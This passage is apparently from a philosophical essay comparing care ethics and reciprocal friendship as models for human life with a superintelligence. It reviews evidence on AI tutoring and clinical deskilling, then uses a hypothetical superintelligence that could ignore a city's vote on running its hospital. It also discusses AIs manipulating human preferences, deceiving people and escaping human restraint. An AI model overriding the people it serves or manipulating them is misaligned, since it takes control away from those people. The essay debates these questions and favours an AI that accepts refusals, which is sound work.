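| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial teaching | Similar courses without the tutor |
| When students used it | In half their maths lessons, in pairs | In remedial sessions, if they chose to ask | Whenever they liked |
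| What it did | Mostly asked guiding questions | Gave hints and withheld answers | Mostly answered directly |
| Effect | +0.26 on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test | −0.37 on final grades in sections of the same course |

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers introduced the topic, set pairs of pupils to work with the AI tutor, and then led a class discussion. About 76 per cent of the tutor's messages asked a question that guided pupils towards the answer, and only 2 per cent gave a solution. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The trial can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the pair work and discussion.

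The Tennessee pupils used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with an AI tutor one click away. Nearly all of them tried the tutor at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. A tutor can hardly strengthen or weaken pupils' abilities if they rarely use it, so this trial is better evidence about getting pupils to accept help than about what the help does.

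The Maryland result looks like enfeeblement. Almost three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and less than 1 per cent were for comments on their own work. The assistant had a setting that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term. Students in courses with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

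However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15 per cent of the students with access in the paper ever used the assistant, which makes this explanation hard to believe. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not quite significant by the usual standard. If the users alone accounted for that fall, their grades would have dropped by nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. The two groups of instructors may have differed in some other way, or those given the assistant may have taught differently once they had it. Each group had only 15 instructors, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

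A larger trial gives better evidence about universities. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, then randomly assigned the classes to start at once or wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. One instructor noticed that fewer students were sending emails or coming to office hours. Those students may have learned more but had less contact with their teacher, which test scores would not measure.

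### Does the design decide the result?

Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that varied how AI helped high school students. Students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. Since both groups had AI help, the different results seem to come from how it helped.

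Even so, making people try first is not always best. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after some reading, or a textbook with an AI tutor they could use freely. Access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with free access did better than those who had to read first.

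This may be because these students were preparing for an exam that rewarded good results, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn. The Decoder reports that students who know they will face a test without AI stay motivated to learn the material. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which people who learned a programming skill with AI scored 17 per cent worse on a later test than those who learned without it. Those who copied the AI's answers did badly, but those who used it to understand the task did not show the same decline. What people want from a helper can therefore matter as much as its design.

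### Doctors who get used to help

Unlike students, who are still learning, professionals may lose an ability they spent years acquiring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence of this. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. They compared the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths, counting only examinations that doctors did without it.

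Before AI was introduced, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. Allowing for chance, the fall of six percentage points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study is a reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse at finding adenomas.

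Even if using AI does weaken doctors' skills, patients might be better off overall. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials, with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the detection rate by 20 per cent when in use. A doctor who starts at 28.4 per cent would then reach about 34 per cent with AI, and fall to about 22 per cent without it if the Polish result holds. On these rough figures, doctors would have to work without AI in nearly half of all examinations before the loss of skill outweighed its help. The balance is less favourable to AI than this, because most of the extra growths that doctors find with it are very small.

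### Confiding in a chatbot

The evidence about emotional reliance is much thinner. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, used care ethics to study how chatbots might affect a troubled person's relationships. They asked 17 people in the United States aged 20 to 25, with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design a chatbot's role in situations such as a family quarrel or telling a friend about one's distress.

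One participant described telling an AI how a particular person usually reacts, so that it could help him choose his words and, if necessary, end the conversation. He then goes back to that person better prepared. But Liu and Ishfaq also warn that chatbots could discourage reciprocity. If a young man takes every problem to a chatbot, his friends never get the chance to help him, and they may be slower to bring him their own.

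A study of 17 people imagining how they would use a chatbot has no effect size and can't establish how often this happens. Replika users were distressed when their companions changed, which shows that people can become strongly attached to an AI, but doesn't show that they have become worse at confiding in anyone else. Finding that out would require following people's friendships for years.

### From a semester to a lifetime

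Short duration is also a weakness of the tutoring trials. The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students in which AI's harm to learning took two years to appear. An eight-week trial could easily miss such harm, and even two years is very short compared with a lifetime in the care of a superintelligence.

The trials also took place when people were still expected to manage without AI. Students had exams ahead of them and human teachers who knew the subject. If a superintelligence did everything and never went away, children would have less reason to learn, and after a few generations there might be no human teachers left. However, it could also be a better teacher than any tutor in these trials. So the trials' results don't settle whether a superintelligence would strengthen or weaken people, but they make it unlikely that help always has the same effect.

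### Which abilities are worth keeping?

A good account of enfeeblement should not count every lost skill as a harm. Few people today can spin wool or shoe a horse, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Other people still know how, anyone who wants to can learn, and blacksmiths have gained no power over the rest of us.

MacIntyre's distinction between means that can be replaced and means that are part of the good itself offers one standard for what to leave to an AI. Doing one's own tax return is like taking the bus to a concert, and an AI can do it instead. Judging one's own desires and reasons, as an independent practical reasoner does, is more like the violins, which are part of the music. A man may still ask an AI whether he should leave his wife, just as he might ask a friend, since on MacIntyre's view everybody needs help with such questions. But he has lost something important if he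 can no longer tell whether the answer is a good one.

MacIntyre would also want people to stay able to give. If an AI sits with Mrs Hale every Tuesday, Elen has her afternoons free but gets less practice in the virtue he calls "just generosity". Leaving Mrs Hale alone for the sake of Elen's character would be cruel, but an AI could handle Mrs Hale's medicine and meals and still leave Elen a reason to visit.

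By a similar standard in care ethics, people should keep the abilities they need to look after one another, even if a machine has better technique. An AI that did the laundry while Anna sat with her mother, Ruth, would be like Kittay's doula. If the AI sat with Ruth every day instead, Anna might gradually forget how to read Ruth's moods. The standard would still allow the AI to take over for a night so that Anna could sleep.

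In a friendship based on reciprocity, what each person can offer the other matters. Walter's skill at spotting a dull speech is worth keeping because Nadia wants his opinion. But if her AI wrote perfect speeches, he would have nothing to correct, even though he was as skilled as before. An AI can make an ability useless without weakening it, and the friendship would suffer much as it would if the ability had weakened.

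These standards fit the colonoscopist less well. Her skill at spotting adenomas is only a means to her patients' health, and she could be just as attentive to them if a machine looked for the adenomas. Pettit's concern with unchecked power gives a better reason to keep the skill, because if every doctor lost it, nobody could tell when the machine was wrong or work without it. Not everyone needs the skill, but enough people must have it to check the AI's work and take over if necessary. Hospitals could preserve it by switching the AI off one day a week. On the rough figures above, in about six of every hundred patients examined that day, doctors would miss adenomas that the AI would have helped them find, and somebody would have to explain the reason to those patients.

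## Is care or reciprocal friendship the better model for living with a superintelligence?

A whole city could face a similar choice. Suppose a superintelligence runs the city's hospital, which treats 10,000 patients a year, of whom 50 die. The residents vote to run the hospital themselves, though they expect deaths to rise to 200 a year. The AI could ignore the vote, and nobody could make it obey.

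Noddings, Kittay, MacIntyre and Aristotle never considered such a hospital, so any answer on their behalf is an inference. The answer depends partly on what kind of dependents the residents are.

### Dependents who keep their own judgement

The residents became dependent because something much better at medicine came along, not because they lost any ability. Their grandparents may have been proud of the 2 per cent figure. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI with human manners, traces vulnerability to people's relations with others as well as to their bodies, which explains how healthy people can be vulnerable.

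Unlike infants, the residents would never outgrow their dependence, and they already hold considered views about hospitals. Ruth is a closer match, but she has neighbours and police who don't depend on Anna. If the whole species depended on one AI, no human could protect the others from it.

### Bill and Lou

Domesticated animals already live as humans might live with a superintelligence. Whole species of them depend on a stronger one, and will continue to. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that this dependence is not undignified and that animals can have agency within it.

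Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, restate the argument with the case of two oxen, Bill and Lou, who had ploughed the fields of a college in Vermont for ten years. Lou injured his leg, and Bill wouldn't work with another ox. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to keep them at no cost, but the college refused, saying that retired oxen would go on eating and producing greenhouse gases, and that Bill and Lou would find the move too stressful.

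Kymlicka and Donaldson reject the view, held by some defenders of animals, that the oxen should never have worked at all. Humans took the ancestors of these animals out of the wild, bred them to need care and left them no immediate way to live without it, so the animals now belong to human society, as its lowest caste. When a society has brought in slaves, justice requires it to accept them as full members. By the same reasoning, they argue, humans owe Bill and Lou citizenship. Citizenship includes protection and provision, such as health care and hay in retirement, but also participation, meaning a say in the purpose of the life they share with humans.

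Domesticated animals can't vote, so somebody has to work out what they want. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka points out that societies have already devised forms of guardianship and "dependent agency" for children and people with cognitive disabilities. Animals could also show their preferences by trying different ways of life. Kymlicka and Donaldson expect that if animals could gradually leave human company, most horses would spend more time with other horses, while many dogs would want more contact with people. Wild animals need a different status, something like sovereignty over their territory.

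People would make better citizens than oxen because they can be held responsible for what they do. Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, objects to *Zoopolis* that animals can't be responsible or accountable for their actions. The residents can explain why they want the hospital, and they would have to answer for the deaths.

The comparison also fits less well because citizenship is meant to put right what humans did to animals by breeding them to need us, and no superintelligence has yet done that to people. At present people are more like the wild animals, with territory and habits of their own. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a good AI would see the danger of "domesticating" humans, for instance by manipulating their preferences, and would avoid it. If the AI kept the hospital for three generations and nobody learned medicine, the residents'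 great-grandchildren would be more like Bill and Lou, and the AI would have caused the helplessness it gave as its reason for staying.

*Zoopolis* also offers little assurance of protection. Kymlicka and Donaldson admit that animals can't effectively resist, so the arrangement depends on human good will. The college described Bill and Lou as members of a community of care and respect while planning to eat them. Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, would base animals' rights on their interests instead of citizenship. People could likewise appeal to their interests if an AI decided they were no longer useful members of society, but they would still need somebody to enforce their rights.

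### What should the AI do about the hospital?

Kymlicka and Donaldson complain that researchers often judge animals' welfare by rates of disease and death. By that measure, an animal in a small, bare cage may be doing very well. A hospital's death rate likewise doesn't measure most of what makes a city a good place to live. Still, 150 more patients would die every year, and they would lose everything else as well.

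Noddings would have the AI first find out why the residents voted as they did. They may be tired of getting no explanations from the hospital, in which case the AI could start explaining and keep control of the hospital. Or they may feel that a city loses something important when it can't look after its own sick. The AI should then take in that feeling, along with the fear of a man who needs a heart operation in March. It could still say no, since a carer may refuse what the cared-for asks, as a parent refuses ice cream before dinner. Noddings distrusts rules for settling such conflicts, which suits a mother who knows both her children but here leaves the decision with the AI.

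Kittay comes closer to telling the AI to leave. In an interview with Potma, in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, she says that the person who receives care must in some way endorse it. Parents like to think that their children will thank them later, but Kittay says that if they don't, "maybe what you did wasn't care". She describes a carer, Peggy, who was trying to get Sesha to do her exercises until she followed Sesha's gaze and saw that Sesha was watching a leaf fall. An AI that kept running the hospital against the residents' wishes might heal them, but it wouldn't be caring for them in Kittay's full sense. It should hand over the hospital and support the new doctors as a doula supports a mother, by taking on the laundry, the records and the ordering so that they have time for the patients.

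Engster argues in *Does Care Need Completing?* (2026) that endorsement neither separates good care from bad nor gives much protection against paternalism. The objection is stronger when the carer is a superintelligence that could talk people into being grateful. Engster prefers an objective standard of good care that includes attentiveness, responsiveness and respect. By that standard, the 150 deaths count against a handover however the residents feel about them, and overruling the residents counts against keeping the hospital. The standard describes the conflict well, but somebody still has to weigh the deaths against overruling the residents.

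MacIntyre would ask what running a hospital does for the people who run it. Church Life Journal explains his view that people who care for one another become better at reasoning together about the goods they share. A speaker in a conversation published by SayIt similarly says that the meaning of work lies in the relationships people build through it as well as in its output. But the patients are part of the city too, and an AI with misericordia wouldn't stand by while someone died whom it could save. MacIntyre's ideas therefore suggest dividing the work. The residents would govern the hospital, with patients or their proxies at the meetings, and would nurse the patients and sit up with them at night. The AI would say frankly how many lives each decision was likely to lose, and would operate when a patient would otherwise die. The death rate might then stay close to 0.5 per cent, though residents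 who wanted to be surgeons would feel they had gained very little.

As a reciprocal friend, the AI would warn the residents and then hand over control. Nadia may tell Walter that he is a fool to give up his treatment, but she can't lock him in the ward. If the city supplied something the AI valued, the AI would also have a reason to respect the vote, because overruling a friend puts the friendship at risk. If the city had nothing to offer, the AI would lose both that reason and its reason to come back if the first winter went badly and the residents changed their minds. A carer would still want to know how the residents were, even after they had sent it away.

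Under any of these answers, a majority should not decide for everyone. A man may refuse an operation for himself, but not for his neighbour's daughter, and the 150 would include people who had voted to keep the AI. Two hospitals would be better. Suppose 5,000 patients a year choose human doctors and 4,000 choose the AI. The other 1,000, who are young children and unconscious people who left no instructions, go to the AI. About 100 patients would die in the hospital with human doctors and 25 in the AI's. That is 75 more deaths than if the AI treated everybody, but the extra risk would fall only on people who had accepted it.

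The residents might add that their hospital protects them if the AI fails, because the city would still have doctors. Suppose that after such a failure, a city without human doctors would lose 10 per cent of its patients in each of the two years it took to train some. That would mean 1,600 more deaths than if human doctors were already in place. At 75 deaths a year, the hospital saves lives overall only if the chance of such a failure is nearly 5 per cent a year or higher. Residents who think failure is less likely than that must want to run a hospital for its own sake. They may be entitled to do so, since people also risk death to climb mountains.

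### Six points of comparison

The hospital shows how the models differ over choice. The table sets out this difference and five others.

| | Care | Friendship based on reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| What the weaker party must give | Nothing in kind, though Noddings and Kittay look for a response | Something the stronger party values |
| What motive the stronger party needs | Concern for people for their own sake | Goodwill, with something to gain as well |
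| What grounds the duty | Need, and the power to meet it | Past benefits and mutual commitments |
| What protects the weaker party | The carer's character, and outsiders who can overrule the carer | What the stronger party would lose |
| What room is left for choice and growth | As much as the carer's attention and respect allow | A good deal, while people have something to contribute |
| What it asks of people now | To make AIs that care, and to find out whether they do | To stay useful, and to make bargains worth keeping |

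The case for friendship is that it gives people the standing Walter has with Nadia and a reason to keep up their abilities. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, observes that marriage makes each partner vulnerable to the other, and says that a bond that lasts only while the company allows it and the customer pays is a subscription. If both partners can be hurt, each has some protection even when the other isn't feeling kind.

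Even if people had something unique that a superintelligence wanted, this wouldn't necessarily protect them. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligence might envy people's capacity to fall in love, have their hearts broken and enjoy a meal. But Van Belle also remarks that some humans value rhinoceroses for their horns. The rhinoceros doesn't benefit from this because it can't stop anyone from taking its horn. An AI curious about heartbreak could keep a few thousand people to study and have no use for the rest.

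Care does not depend on people continuing to have something to offer in return. It also allows a firmer commitment than a bargain does. Hinton wants AI to "care about us more than it cares about itself", and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes this to mean that the machine may have other goals, but that no gain in them, however large, should justify crossing the limits that care requires.

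Care can still go wrong by doing too much. On Rousse's reading, Christian treats enfeeblement as a distorted form of care, like spoiling a child. If that is right, the remedy is better care, and people needn't earn their independence by being useful.

However, most of the reasons that care ethicists and MacIntyre give for caring would apply to a superintelligence no more than they applied to Vera. The remaining reason is that someone needs help and the carer can give it without unreasonable sacrifice. This would demand a lot of a superintelligence, because it could probably run a hospital with less sacrifice than Vera would make by giving Joseph his lunch.

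Neither model protects people well once nobody can overrule the AI, because courts, inspectors and even the freedom to leave would then depend on its consent. People would have to rely on its character, or on the character of other AIs strong enough to restrain it.

### Does an AI already owe people something?

Perhaps a superintelligence wouldn't be quite like Vera. She received nothing from anybody, whereas today's AIs learned what they know largely from human work. One could use MacIntyre's ideas to argue as follows:

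1. The AI became able to reason through what people wrote, recorded and built.
2. Anyone who becomes able to reason through other people's help belongs to their network of giving and receiving.
3. Members of such a network owe help to other members in need, including those who never helped them.
4. Therefore the AI owes help to people, including Joseph, who never wrote a word.

If the argument works, the AI couldn't meet its obligation by curing one disease and leaving. But the second premise is doubtful. Elen's parents and her reading teacher wanted her to do well, whereas a woman who posted a soup recipe in 2009 wasn't trying to help an AI, and the companies that trained on the recipe wanted a product. Even between friends, it is doubtful that an uninvited benefit creates an obligation, and in this case the giver didn't know she was giving anything.

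A defender could reply that Elen also owes something to people who never had her in mind, such as those who shaped the language she speaks. But she owes them only because she gained from what they did, and it is unclear whether an AI can gain anything. If it has no interests, nobody has done it any good, so it has nothing to repay. If it does, it is a being that people have made for their own purposes, owned and switched off when they liked. A master who taught his slave to read couldn't claim the slave's loyalty in return. People might even owe something to the AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think that people who created such an AI would probably have duties to it like those of a parent to a child.

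An AI would clearly owe people much only if it had interests and they had treated it well. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, would base an AI's moral standing on its relationships, since nobody can verify what goes on inside it. That might give people a reason to treat an AI well before they know whether it can suffer, but it wouldn't show that the AI had benefited.

Even a sound argument might not persuade a superintelligence. Van Belle lists principles that such a mind might hold and has little confidence that favouring one's parents would be among them, because care for parents seems to have developed in human societies where old people passed on what they knew. Membership of a network does not guarantee good treatment either. MacIntyre says, in a passage reprinted in For Work / Against Work, that relationships of giving and receiving generally also express established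 hierarchies of power, which often hinder people in pursuing what is good for them.

### While AI still needs people

For now, people and AIs depend on each other. AIs need people to build their chips, run the power stations and decide what they learn. People rely on AIs for more and more of their work, but they could still decide not to build a superintelligence, a choice the ancestors of Bill and Lou did not have. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* predicts that advanced AI will also reduce people's need for one another, so the networks they might turn to for help against an AI could shrink at the same time.

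Reciprocal friendship therefore has its best chance now, while each side has something the other needs. But a bargain made now would have to last after the AI had stopped needing people. Humanity would be like a man who worked for a firm for forty years in return for a pension, and then saw the firm take over the government and the courts. His claim would still be valid, but he would have to rely on the firm's honesty because he could no longer enforce it.

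Mutual need can also be dangerous. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) cites the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that people and AIs could go to war because each was vulnerable to the other, even if both meant well. The paper proposes bringing up AIs as good parents bring up children, by supporting their autonomy. It predicts that such AIs would deceive people less and make better decisions in situations their training hadn't covered, which researchers could test before anyone's life depended on it.

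Van Belle thinks that people should also behave better towards one another. He imagines aliens who have seen all our news and entertainment and will land in 2040, and asks whether we would want them to find us at war. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) likewise predicts that how people treat nature and AI today will determine how a superintelligence treats people. Some influence is likely, since AIs learn from records of human conduct, but those records don't determine which lessons an AI would draw. An AI that read about Bill and Lou could conclude that the strong may use the weak as they please, or that the college had behaved badly.

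Van Belle also proposes "recurprocity", a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity". A superintelligence might treat people well in the hope that a still greater AI would one day treat it the same way. This would give it a future in which it was the weaker party, which Vera lacks. But the hope makes sense only if the later AI knew and cared how the earlier one had behaved. If the earlier AI designed its successor, it could simply make the successor kind to AIs and indifferent to people.

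### Care with a right to refuse

Care and friendship overlap more than the table suggests. Earp and colleagues define care as giving benefits in response to need, without expecting direct compensation, and their examples include best friends as well as parents and children. A relationship between people and a superintelligence could drop the requirement that each side have something valuable to give and keep the rest of friendship, including each side's right to run its own life.

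Rights could take at least two forms. *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether humans and artificial persons would share a constitution or live as two peoples, and whether someone could choose to live under the other people's laws. These two arrangements resemble citizenship and sovereignty in *Zoopolis*. Under a shared constitution, the AI would have a say in the city's vote and have to accept the result. If they were two peoples, the residents would own their hospital outright, the AI would have its own across the border, and patients could cross. The second form suits people who want to keep their own way of life, provided the AI leaves them enough land, energy and knowledge to do so.

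Both forms depend on the AI's willingness to respect them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) remarks that the legal question now is whether to recognise AIs, but that it may one day be whether they recognise us. Rights that an AI could cancel don't free people from domination. They are still worth having, because an AI that has publicly accepted a definite limit can't cross it without people noticing, whereas an AI with only a general duty to be caring can always say it knew best.

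Care is the better model for a superintelligence's motive, because it doesn't depend on people having anything the superintelligence needs. But friends can refuse each other's help, so friendship is the better model for the limits on what the AI may do. Friendship is also the better guide to the present, when people can still insist on conditions. The most valuable condition would be that nobody builds a superintelligence until there is good evidence that it would care about people and accept their refusals.

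An AI like that would let the residents have their hospital while keeping its own open to anyone. It would send the residents its hospital's death figures every month and offer to train their surgeons. About 75 people it could have saved would probably die in the first year, and in the second year it would ask the residents again.
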